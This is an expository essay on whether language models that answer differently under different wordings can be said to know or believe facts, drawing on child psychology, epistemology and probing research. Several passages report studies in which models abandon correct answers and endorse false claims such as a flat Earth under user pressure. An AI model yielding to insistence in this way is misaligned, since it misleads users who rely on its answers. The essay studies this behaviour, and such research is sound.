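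Robert Siegler found a similar difference between children who gave the same answers. He asked children which side of a balance would go down when weights hung at various distances from the centre. Many five-year-olds and eight-year-olds based their answers only on the weights. But the eight-year-olds moved their heads as if they were also looking at the distances, and a separate test confirmed that they had noticed them. After instruction, they were more likely than the five-year-olds to adopt a better rule. Siegler's later work on arithmetic showed that one child often uses several strategies in the same period, recalling the answer to one sum and counting on fingers for the next, so there is no single method for a test to detect.

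Standard tests can hide such mixtures because they allow only one answer. Acredolo and colleagues (1989) had three puppets each propose an answer to a conservation problem and asked children how likely each answer was to be right. A third of the children gave some credence to more than one answer on number problems, and 74 per cent did on area problems. Many who consistently failed the standard test thought the correct answer was defensible.

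Yuko Munakata explains mixed results of this kind by proposing that mental representations vary in strength. Her account fits the behaviour of three-year-olds who sort cards by colour and then have to switch to sorting by shape. Many go on sorting by colour, although they can correctly say where trucks go in the shape game. On Munakata's account, their grasp of the new rule is strong enough to answer a simple question but too weak to overcome the old rule when a red truck brings both to mind. If so, they should also fail questions that mention the colour, such as where the red trucks go in the shape game. Munakata and Yerys (2001) found that children did about as badly on these questions as at sorting.

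### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, like a personality trait. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants one and be surprised to find none. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he holds that having enough of this pattern, robustly and across many situations, is all there is to having the belief. People can fit only part of a pattern, just as they can be outgoing at work and shy at parties, and then neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right.

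Part of the pattern consists of conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. To avoid the question of whether language models have any, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk, which leaves them out. A model believes* something if it:

- consistently states it when asked;
- often states it when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
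- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel therefore doubted that the model had a belief* about this. By contrast, he thought language models were stable enough about Paris being the capital of France to count as believing* it.

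A model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany under six of ten wordings partly meets the condition about direct questions. The case that it believes* this would be stronger if it declined to answer the other four and routinely treated Berlin as the capital when planning diplomatic visits. Confidently answering Hamburg and planning a visit there would weaken the case. Schwitzgebel recommends judging whether the model fits the conditions well enough for the purpose at hand. Six out of ten might be enough for a quiz partner but not for an automatic travel agent. Even a perfect fit would establish only belief*, because knowledge also requires at least that the belief be true.

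*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's view with representationalism, which identifies a belief with an inner feature that causes the pattern of behaviour. A representationalist could say that a model fully stores the fact about Berlin but that something blocks it under four wordings. Behaviour would then be only indirect evidence of what the model stores, and researchers would also want to use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read the model's internal activations.

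### Information that only some questions reach

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and cannot produce it. Jack has the information but can use it to answer only some questions.

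Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of someone's mind must specify which information is available under which conditions. They record this in an "access table", with a condition in each row and the information available under it. Suppose that a researcher asks a model for David Guetta's occupation in ten wordings, six of which use his own name and four his pseudonym, Jack Back. A model that succeeds only with his own name would have this table:

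| Condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| The question names David Guetta | He is a DJ |
| The question names Jack Back | Nothing that leads to the right answer |

Divided information differs from uncertainty. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, working with a police artist, produces a sketch of a fat man without a beard. She is confident both times, whereas a witness who was unsure about the beard would hesitate. Similarly, a model is uncertain if it gives Berlin a probability of 60 per cent under each of ten wordings, and divided if it gives Berlin 99 per cent under six of them and Hamburg 99 per cent under the other four. The average probability of Berlin is about 60 per cent in both cases, but only the uncertain model will often change its answer when a researcher samples repeatedly from one wording.

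Elga and Rayo prefer Schwitzgebel's test for belief, which is whether a person has enough of the dispositions that usually go with the belief. They reject the rule that a person believes whatever is available to them under at least one condition. Their position implies that any-correct accuracy, which counts a question as answered if the model answers correctly under at least one wording, is a poor measure of what a language model believes, even when none of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

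### When a user insists on a wrong answer

A model may also abandon a correct answer because a user disputes it, which is different from sensitivity to wording. A paraphrase gives the model no reason to change its answer, but a user who insists that the answer is wrong gives it a claim to consider and perhaps a reason to be agreeable. The repeated question in the standard conservation task is more like a user's objection than a paraphrase, because the words stay the same and the child may take the repetition as a sign of disapproval.

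Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, separated the two effects by starting only from facts that a model got right under two independent wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, asserted a plausible false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several ways. The table shows results for three of the eight small models they ran on their own computers. The last two columns give the share of correct answers among cases where the model had accepted the false answer.

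| Model | Passed both wordings (%) | Then accepted the false answer (%) | Correct later in the same conversation (%) | Correct in a new conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.9 | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.1 | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 4.5 | 92.5 | 100 | 87.1 |

Llama and the larger Qwen model passed the two-wording test on about the same share of the 1,500 questions, but Llama accepted false answers under pressure far more often. Answering correctly in two wordings evidently doesn't keep a model from yielding to pressure. A model that accepts a false answer may still be able to give the correct one. The DeepSeek model accepted the false answer in 62 cases and got all 62 right when asked again in the same conversation.

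The later questions also differed in wording, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's failures. The final question was always worded the same and included an instruction to disregard earlier claims. Llama answered 16 correctly when given the whole conversation and 42 when the earlier text contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Since the final wording was constant, the conversation must have caused the difference. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no difference that remained significant after statistical correction, so the effect may be specific to Llama.

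Wording still matters in these experiments. In new conversations, Llama missed 33 of the 300 facts that it had earlier given correctly twice. It was under no pressure, but the prompt had an extra sentence telling it to answer independently. That sentence, or strict grading, may explain the failures. The wording of the pressure had an even clearer effect. Two of the researchers wrote twelve alternative ways of contradicting a model, and the three models tested gave way to these 13 to 29 percentage points less often, on average, than to the standard contradiction.

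In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would hold on to much better-known facts under pressure. A core belief is one that much of a person's thinking depends on, so people normally keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. The researchers tried to talk sixteen models into five claims: that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain and 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, but offered no evidence for the claims themselves.

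All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Some of their eight successors from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship but yielded to sceptical arguments about their own knowledge. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not hold these facts as core beliefs under the conditions tested.

Their scoring may make giving way look more common than it is. They counted a model as giving way at a turn if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement in any of five runs. Each conversation lasted twenty turns, so a model had 100 opportunities to give way on each claim. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so each time, it would give way at least once 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Turns in one conversation are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a single failure in 100 opportunities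 is weak evidence of instability.

A model may also give way because it is playing along. GPT-4o said "Let us walk together on this shared ground" before it declared the Earth flat, which sounds more like joining a game than changing its mind. The researchers excluded answers that a model explicitly framed as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining answers could still be pretence. They also did not test people, some of whom might humour a persistent stranger too.

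These results are evidence against the stability that Schwitzgebel requires of a belief*, but they are poor evidence that a model lacks the underlying fact. Never changing an answer would not be a sign of knowledge either. When a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it again in two new conversations and had it give an answer only if the two agreed. Across two models, this remedy cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 to zero.

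### What partial knowledge predicts

If a model is right under six wordings and wrong under four, a sceptic could say that calling this "partial knowledge" only renames the data and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo face the same complaint about access tables, since a table with a separate row for every question would only list what a person does. They reply that the rows must be fine enough to capture the person's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. A good table can therefore be used to predict how the person would answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

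According to the table for David Guetta, new wordings will succeed if they use his name and fail if they use his pseudonym. The original ten answers already provide some evidence for this. Six successes placed at random among the ten wordings would match the six that used his name only once in 210 times. That figure means little if the researcher found the grouping by searching the answers for a feature that separated them, because ten sentences differ in many ways. The researcher should choose the grouping in advance or test it on new wordings. If no grouping predicts the new answers better than assuming a 60 per cent chance of success for every wording, the sceptic is right about that fact.

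Partial knowledge should also develop in a particular order. In Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's experiment, mismatches between speech and gesture came before mastery, and on Munakata's account, children should be able to answer questions without a competing cue before they can answer questions with one. A model should likewise be able to retrieve a fact under a familiar name before it can under an obscure one. Nishida and colleagues' results fit this, since Pythia-12B answered correctly with only the main name nearly five times as often as with only the alternative. They tested the finished model, but Pythia's developers also released copies saved during training, so researchers could check for each fact whether success with the main name usually came first. If the successes were unrelated lucky guesses, they would appear in no consistent order.

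A small amount of training should help most where the model already has the fact. Researchers could train the model on the difficult kind of wording, using other facts so that the training does not supply the answers, and then ask the original questions again. If the wording was the obstacle, the model should improve on facts it had previously given under some wordings, and hardly at all on facts it had never given under any.

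Brainerd's criticism applies to this experiment too. If accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent on one group of facts and from 10 to 30 on the other, the first group ends higher but both have gained 20 points. Improvement on both would suggest that the training had taught the model to guess better or to handle the task in general. Only a larger gain on the partly available facts, tested in the wordings that failed before, would support the claim that the model already had part of the knowledge.

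## What theories of knowledge say about answers that depend on wording

Partial knowledge is still knowledge of something, and a sceptic can deny that a model with fragile answers has even that much. The sceptic's argument has two premises:

1. Someone who is right about a fact only by luck does not know it.
2. A correct answer that a trivial rewording of the question would have changed is right only by luck.

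If both are true, a model that gives such an answer does not know the fact. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue similarly in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model's success on a benchmark does not reflect genuine competence if the model fails on trivial variations of it, though they accept that failures can also mislead.

A simple case for testing the argument is the hypothetical model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". We assume sampling is off, so the model gives the same two answers every time.

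### Luck in the question and luck in the answer

The first premise, that a belief which is true only by luck is not knowledge, has wide support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, a true belief without good support "may as well be a lucky guess". Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even a true belief with good support can fall short of knowledge. In an example that Fierro and colleagues use, John sees an animal in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but there is a real sheep in the field where John can't see it. John has a good reason for his belief, but it is true by luck, and most philosophers deny that he knows. They have not agreed on what he lacks, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. The premise is therefore more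 secure than any full definition of knowledge.

But only some kinds of luck exclude knowledge. A student who revised a single chapter and finds that the exam covers it is lucky in the questions she got, but she still knows the answers. A student who ticks boxes at random doesn't know the answers, even if luck makes them correct. In the second premise, the sceptic assumes that a fragile answer is like the second student's. It could be more like the first's, if the model has the fact and happened to get a wording that retrieves it.

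The model's response to the other wording is evidence about whether it knows the answer. If it said "I don't know", it would be like the student facing a chapter she hadn't revised. A confident answer of "Hamburg" is worse, because it suggests that the process that produced "Berlin" can just as easily produce a false answer.

### Tracking, safety and competence

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly which luck knowledge excludes. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person's belief must track the truth. On his account, a person knows a proposition p by a method M if:

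1. p is true;
2. the person believes p by using M;
3. if p were false and the person used M to decide whether p, they would not believe p;
4. if p were true and the person used M to decide whether p, they would believe p.

To apply the third condition to the model, suppose that the treaty reunifying Germany in 1990 had made Bonn the capital. Books and websites would have said so, and a model that learned this from them would presumably answer Bonn. A model that names Berlin because it is the German city mentioned most often would probably still answer Berlin, and so fail the condition. Researchers can't train a large model on the text of an alternative history, but as a rough substitute they can ask about Australia and Turkey, whose best-known cities are not their capitals. A model that answers Canberra and Ankara is not simply naming famous cities.

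The fourth condition is harder for the model to meet. Berlin is the capital, but the model says Hamburg when asked in the second wording, so it fails the condition unless the two wordings count as different methods.

A belief is epistemically safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. An early version of this condition, which Ernest Sosa put forward in 1999, considers only the belief in question. That version is too easy to meet here, because Berlin could not easily have failed to be the capital. Later versions, such as Duncan Pritchard's, also count other false answers that the person could easily have reached in the same way. Hamburg, the model's answer to the other wording, is one of those, so its correct answer is unsafe if answering both wordings counts as using the same method.

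A model that answers "Berlin" under one wording and "I don't know" under another can satisfy safety, because a refusal is not a false answer, but still fail Nozick's fourth condition. Researchers who score refusals and wrong answers alike therefore cannot tell whether a model's correct answers are unsafe or merely hard to obtain.

Sosa later gave up safety as a requirement for ordinary knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target without hitting because of the skill, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, exercised in suitable conditions. A shot can meet the same standard even if it might easily have missed, as when a gust nearly arose but didn't, because the archer still deserves credit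 for the hit.

Sosa's account is the most favourable to fragile answers, because it depends on why the model said Berlin and not on what it would have said if the wording had been different. But a competence has to produce success across a normal range of conditions. An archer who can hit the target only from one patch of grass is not a skilled archer. If the model fails only on double negatives and archaic phrasing, those failures don't count against its competence, just as misses in gusty wind don't count against an archer's. But "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" is an ordinary sentence, though slightly clumsy, and failing on it is evidence that the model lacks the competence.

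### What counts as the same method

These verdicts depend on how one describes the method. Nozick added methods to his account to handle cases like the following. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she knows he is well, because she can see him and would notice by looking if he weren't. The table shows the results for the Berlin answer under two descriptions of the model's method.

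| Condition | Method: completing this exact sentence | Method: answering ordinary questions about Germany's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's third | Met if the model learned the fact from text | Met if the model learned the fact from text |
| Nozick's fourth | Met | Not met |
| Safety | Met | Not met if the other answer is Hamburg; met if it is a refusal |
| Sosa's competence | Met only if success with one sentence counts as a competence | Doubtful |

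On the narrow description, too many correct answers count as knowledge. With sampling off, a model always gives the same answer to the same text, so every correct answer to a question with a settled answer would be safe. Harding and Sharadin give a counterexample in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, and will do so every time it gets that prompt, but this is not evidence that it can add.

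Describing the method very broadly makes knowledge too hard to get. If the method is "answering questions on this topic", it includes convoluted questions that many people would get wrong. But a person who knows Germany's capital still knows it even if she stumbles over a question with a triple negative.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that theories based on reliable methods have no principled way to decide how generally to describe a method, which philosophers call the generality problem. In a dispute about a model, each side can choose the description that gives the verdict it wants. The defender can say that the model was answering one particular sentence, which it does reliably, and the sceptic can say that it was answering a question about capitals, which it gets wrong in other wordings.

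One possible solution is to group wordings by what happens inside the model, so that two wordings belong to the same method if the same process handles both. That requires evidence beyond the model's answers. Another is to group them by use. Harding and Sharadin recommend something like this for claims about what a model can do in a particular setting. They would consider only changes to the input that could actually occur in that setting. A model serving as a museum guide with a fixed menu of questions would then have a much easier test to pass than a chatbot open to anyone.

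Grouping by use makes sense for deciding whether to rely on a model. It works less well as an account of knowledge, because it implies that the same model knows the capital of Germany in the museum but not outside it. At the least, researchers should choose the range of wordings before they see which ones the model fails.

### Knowledge that fails to show

People can know things they cannot reliably express. In "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966), Colin Radford describes Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows no English history. In *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Ambardekar recounts that Jean hesitates, needs prompts and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, but gets five out of ten right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. He then supposes that he picked it up on a Shakespeare course. Radford held that Jean knew the date because he remembered it, even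 though he didn't believe his own answer.

Guessing is unlikely to explain Jean's score. If all ten questions asked for dates, and he guessed each from fifty plausible years, the chance of five or more correct answers would be less than one in a million. The prompts may have helped him, but he had evidently retained something. A single answer of Berlin is much weaker evidence, because a model could guess it from a handful of large German cities.

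Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested people's reactions to a similar case. Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, and guesses 1603. Of 30 passers-by on a university campus, 87 per cent said that Kate knew the date. Of another 30, only 37 per cent said that she believed it. Changing "believe" to "think" in the question raised the figure to 77 per cent, possibly because some people took "think" to mean "suspect".

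Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe her answer. They argue that stored information guides what she writes, and that this is enough for belief in the sense that matters to knowledge, even though she doesn't consciously assent to the date. They also found that people's judgements fit this view when the question brought out that sense of belief. If they are right, neither knowledge nor belief requires confidence.

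Ambardekar has other doubts about Radford's case. If Jean has good reason to distrust his memory, that reason may undermine his knowledge, and if he has none, his doubt may be too irrational for him to count as knowing. Ambardekar therefore replaces the case with one in which a cautious student works out the date 1603 from clues in two textbooks. She is unsure of one step, so she writes the date down but suspends judgement until she can check. Ambardekar holds that she knows the date without fully believing it. This example seems less convincing than Kate's case, since the better the student's reason for suspending judgement, the less clear it is that she knows.

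Jean and Kate both give the right answer, whereas anyone who says that a fragile model knows a fact also has to explain a wrong answer. Kate's case would be closer if she had written 1605 in her panic. It would still be natural to say that she knew the date, but only because there is other evidence. She recited it that morning and would probably remember it on the way home. For a model, the corresponding evidence would come from other questions about the same fact.

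#### Masks

Philosophers say that in cases like Kate's, something has masked a disposition. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to a filter that blocks every harmful reply before the user sees it. The filtered system cannot produce harmful text for its users, but the model inside it still has the ability to generate such text.

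A sceptic can fairly ask what the mask is, since anyone could call a brick fragile and say that something unknown is protecting it. With the vase, we can point to the wrap, explain how it absorbs the impact, and take it off. Engineers can likewise switch off a filter and see what the model produces. A defender who says that a wording masked the model's knowledge should be able to identify the feature responsible and predict that removing it will restore correct answers on facts not yet tested. McGarrigle and Donaldson did something similar with the naughty teddy.

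If an experimenter suspects that a model fails because it lacks some piece of information, they can supply it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that process images as well as text. The method compares how often a model succeeds at a task unaided, with the information the task presupposes, and with false information in its place. A large improvement with the correct information suggests that the model failed because it lacked that information. But the information must not give away the answer, as some of BERT's background passages did.

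The sceptic also has to identify a cause. A sturdy vase with a small explosive taped to its base will shatter when dropped, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a sceptic who calls a correct answer a false success is claiming that something other than knowledge produced it, and can reasonably be asked what that was. For the Berlin answer, the obvious candidate is how often the city appears in the training text, and the questions about Canberra and Ankara would help to test this. If neither side can identify a cause, the pair of answers remains unexplained, and there is no more reason to call the knowledge "masked" than to call the correct answer "lucky".

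### Two names for one thing

Some rewordings would change a well-informed person's answer too. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, but both are Venus. In "On Sense and Reference" (1892), Gottlob Frege used the evening star and the morning star to argue that a name has a sense, which is a way of presenting an object, as well as a reference, which is the object itself. This explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be a discovery when "Hesperus is Hesperus" is not. An astronomer who doesn't know they are the same object could therefore know that Hesperus is visible after sunset and sincerely deny that Phosphorus is. Her denial would be mistaken, but it wouldn't show that she was only guessing about Hesperus.

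Saul Kripke made the problem harder in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979). Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and says in French that Londres is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours without translating it into French. He now says in English that London is not pretty, but still says in French that Londres is. Pierre is not illogical, since he has no way of telling that the two names refer to one city. Yet the question of whether he believes that London is pretty seems to have no good answer.

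Another of Kripke's cases involves only one name. Peter learns that Paderewski was a pianist and later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, so he wrongly assumes they are two men. When asked whether Paderewski had musical talent, he will say yes or no depending on which man he thinks the question is about.

Replacing one name with another can therefore change what one must know to answer a question, even though the correct answer stays the same. The model that gave David Guetta's occupation correctly, but not Jack Back's, could have been in the astronomer's position. Answering the question about Jack Back requires knowing both that Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is Guetta. Requiring paraphrases to have the same truth conditions still allows such pairs, but forbidding new sub-questions excludes them, because the reworded question adds "Who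 is Jack Back?"

Tests that vary names are still useful, but researchers should interpret a failure on an alias as a failure on the combination of the person's identity and the fact about them. To test these separately, researchers can ask who Jack Back is, or state that he is David Guetta and then ask for Jack Back's occupation. The second test supplies the identity without revealing that he is a DJ. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact about Guetta but lacked the link between the names. If it still fails, Frege's point no longer explains the failure.

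Failures on spelling variants are harder to excuse, because a reader who knows who J. M. Coetzee is is unlikely to take "J M Coetzee" to be someone else. Translations are closer to Pierre's case. A model that answers a question about London correctly in English but incorrectly in French may be failing to connect the city's two names rather than lacking the fact.

These cases do not excuse the Hamburg answer either. Both sentences contain the words "capital" and "Germany", and neither uses a second name for the country or the city. Pierre's history also explains his contradiction, since he learned about the city twice, by separate routes. Anyone who defends the model by comparing it to Pierre would need evidence of something similar in its training.

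### Five definitions adapted to models

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, then asked philosophers and computer scientists which ones they accepted. All of the definitions except the third, which allows truth to be relative to the knower, also require the proposition p to be true. The survey columns give percentages.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know p | Consistency under paraphrase | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
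|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in p and in all that follows from it, and no belief that implies its denial | Required | 49 disagree | 52 agree |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in p and a rationale for it | Not required | 47 agree, 34 disagree | 57 agree |
| Knowledge as a basic state | p in its "knowledge bank" | Not required | 84 disagree | 57 disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | A belief in p that is due only to truthfulness | Not stated | 62 agree | 57 agree |
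| Useful prediction | Probable belief in p and in its relevant consequences | Required, with some errors allowed | 60 disagree | 36 disagree, 31 agree |

(Fierro and colleagues credit the second definition to Nozick, although his own theory replaced justification with the tracking conditions.)

The first definition requires consistent answers across paraphrases because paraphrases express the same proposition. If a model is confident under one wording that Berlin is Germany's capital and under another that Hamburg is, each belief implies that the other is false. The fifth definition relaxes the requirement to a probability threshold, for example 95 per cent. Under the virtue definition, an answer that changes with the wording is at least suspicious, because something other than truthfulness seems to have influenced it.

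According to Fierro and colleagues, most researchers who measure models' knowledge rely loosely on the first or the fifth definition. But in practice they usually credit a model with a fact if it gives the right answer to one wording. The Berlin model counts as knowing the capital under that practice, even though it does not meet the definition behind it.

Taken literally, the first definition is far too strict for people, because it requires a believer to accept everything that follows logically from a belief. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Fierro and colleagues' own example shows the difficulty. With sampling off, Llama-3 8B told them that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals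 under the first definition. It does know this under the second, since it gave a sound step-by-step explanation, and under the fifth, since mammals mostly don't lay eggs.

The conclusion that Llama lacks knowledge depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and a zoologist might give all the same answers as Llama. So the apparent contradiction may come from how we interpret a general statement. A claim by Llama that no mammal lays eggs would be better evidence against knowledge.

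#### The survey

The survey had 105 respondents, of whom about 53 were philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24 per cent of philosophers and 55 per cent of computer scientists). Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know anything, though some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

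The philosophers and the computer scientists were also divided among themselves on whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. A third of the philosophers wanted a different definition for non-humans, and 30 per cent wanted the same one. Among the computer scientists, 44 per cent wanted different definitions and 34 per cent wanted the same one.

These are small groups of volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and the answers date from 2024, when the models were much weaker. With 38 computer scientists, a figure of 34 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. To keep the survey's first definition short, Fierro and colleagues also left out the part that matters most here, that a believer must accept the consequences of a belief. Computer scientists who agreed that knowledge is true belief were therefore not endorsing a requirement of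 consistency across wordings, and the results don't show how many experts would. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in the fifth definition may have put some people off.

### Capability without knowledge

A claim about what a model can do avoids some of these disputes, because a capability doesn't require belief. Harding and Sharadin begin with the usual view that a person who would succeed at a task if she tried has the ability to do it. To avoid assuming that models try to do anything, they ask instead whether the task best explains the model's output. For instance, a model can add if, under some conditions, it reliably gets the sum right whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at addition.

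They suggest testing the explanation by checking that the output changes when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that a user has told to output 57 fails the first part of the test, because it will still output 57 for 24 + 34.

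By this test the Berlin answer does not count as an attempt to name Germany's capital, because a rewording that shouldn't matter changed it. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that are not attempts and judges the model on the rest. Suppose a model's answers to 40 out of 100 questions change under rewording, and 57 of the other 60 are correct. The model succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts and seems highly capable, but if half of the 40 discarded answers are right in the wording a user chooses, she will get correct answers only 77 per cent of the time. Harding and Sharadin recognise part of the problem and advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. Anyone using their procedure should therefore also report the share of outputs discarded.

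They also treat wording in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It is an irrelevant detail that should not change the output, but experimenters may also adjust it to bring out a capability, since some models do better with worked examples or a different style of prompt. The same rewording could therefore disqualify an answer or reveal an ability. Their emphasis on the setting in which people will use the model partly resolves this. If users will write their own questions, the model has to handle ordinary variation in wording, not just one carefully chosen prompt.

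Some recent technical definitions make stability part of having a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if a model's average performance across questions and prompts is well above a baseline and withstands minor changes to both. It calls a capability latent if prompting, or direct adjustment of the model's internal state, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of solving a task, to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against the opposite error of treating one failed item as a missing capability, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused the failure. None of these definitions settles whether the model knows that Berlin is the capital,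 but a researcher would need more than two answers to apply any of them.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Most theories of knowledge require belief, and unstable answers are a reason to doubt that models have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but they regard instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. On one influential theory, a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of how its actions serve its goals. If a small change of wording makes a model behave very differently, there may be no stable set of beliefs and goals that explains its behaviour. The problem also arises on theories that identify beliefs with internal representations, because a representation that guides behaviour under one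 prompt but not the next may not have the role of a belief.

One of two replies that Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This is plausible when a model writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another. But if two conversations contain paraphrases of the same question, it would mean that one short-lived agent believes Germany's capital is Berlin and another believes it is Hamburg. Neither agent is unstable, but only because each was asked once, and this doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the model.

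The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying answers, and that the model sometimes says what it does not believe. This could explain why a model gives in when a user insists that the Earth is flat. It doesn't explain the Hamburg answer, since nothing in the second sentence suggests that the user wants it. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves regard the evidence as inconclusive and call for more research on how stable models are across prompts.

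Millière and Buckner describe an argument from ordinary conversation by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that people are justified in saying that chatbots answer questions, as they would be with a person, and that answering questions presupposes beliefs. Even if this is right, it establishes only that a model has some beliefs. It doesn't determine which of the model's answers to the two questions about Germany, if either, expresses what it believes. Schwitzgebel's view that a belief can be partly present fits such a case more easily.

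If knowledge requires belief and models have no beliefs, then the sceptic is right that the model doesn't know the capital of Germany. But this argument doesn't depend on luck or wording, so it would also apply to a model that answered Berlin to every wording anyone tried.

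## What a model's internal states can show

Some theories identify beliefs with internal representations, which makes what happens inside a model directly relevant to whether it believes anything. It also matters for explaining why an answer changed. Suppose a model outputs "Hamburg" when one wording of a question asks for Germany's capital, but its intermediate computations still represent Berlin as the capital. That would be good evidence of concealed competence. Psychologists similarly used children's gestures as a second source of evidence about what the children had noticed but not said.

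### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that every layer produces for each token. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a simple case in which a researcher gives the model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", records the activations at one layer, and labels each statement's activations true or false. The researcher trains the probe on the activations and labels, not the sentences, and then tests it on activations from new statements.

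The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b are set by training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of roughly this kind that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3 8B. The model had therefore computed something closely related to truth well before its final layer.

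A probe can find information the model never uses. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. Similarly, a probe may extract the fact about Berlin from activations that have no influence on the model's answer.

A probe may also detect something other than truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. What the probes detected correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

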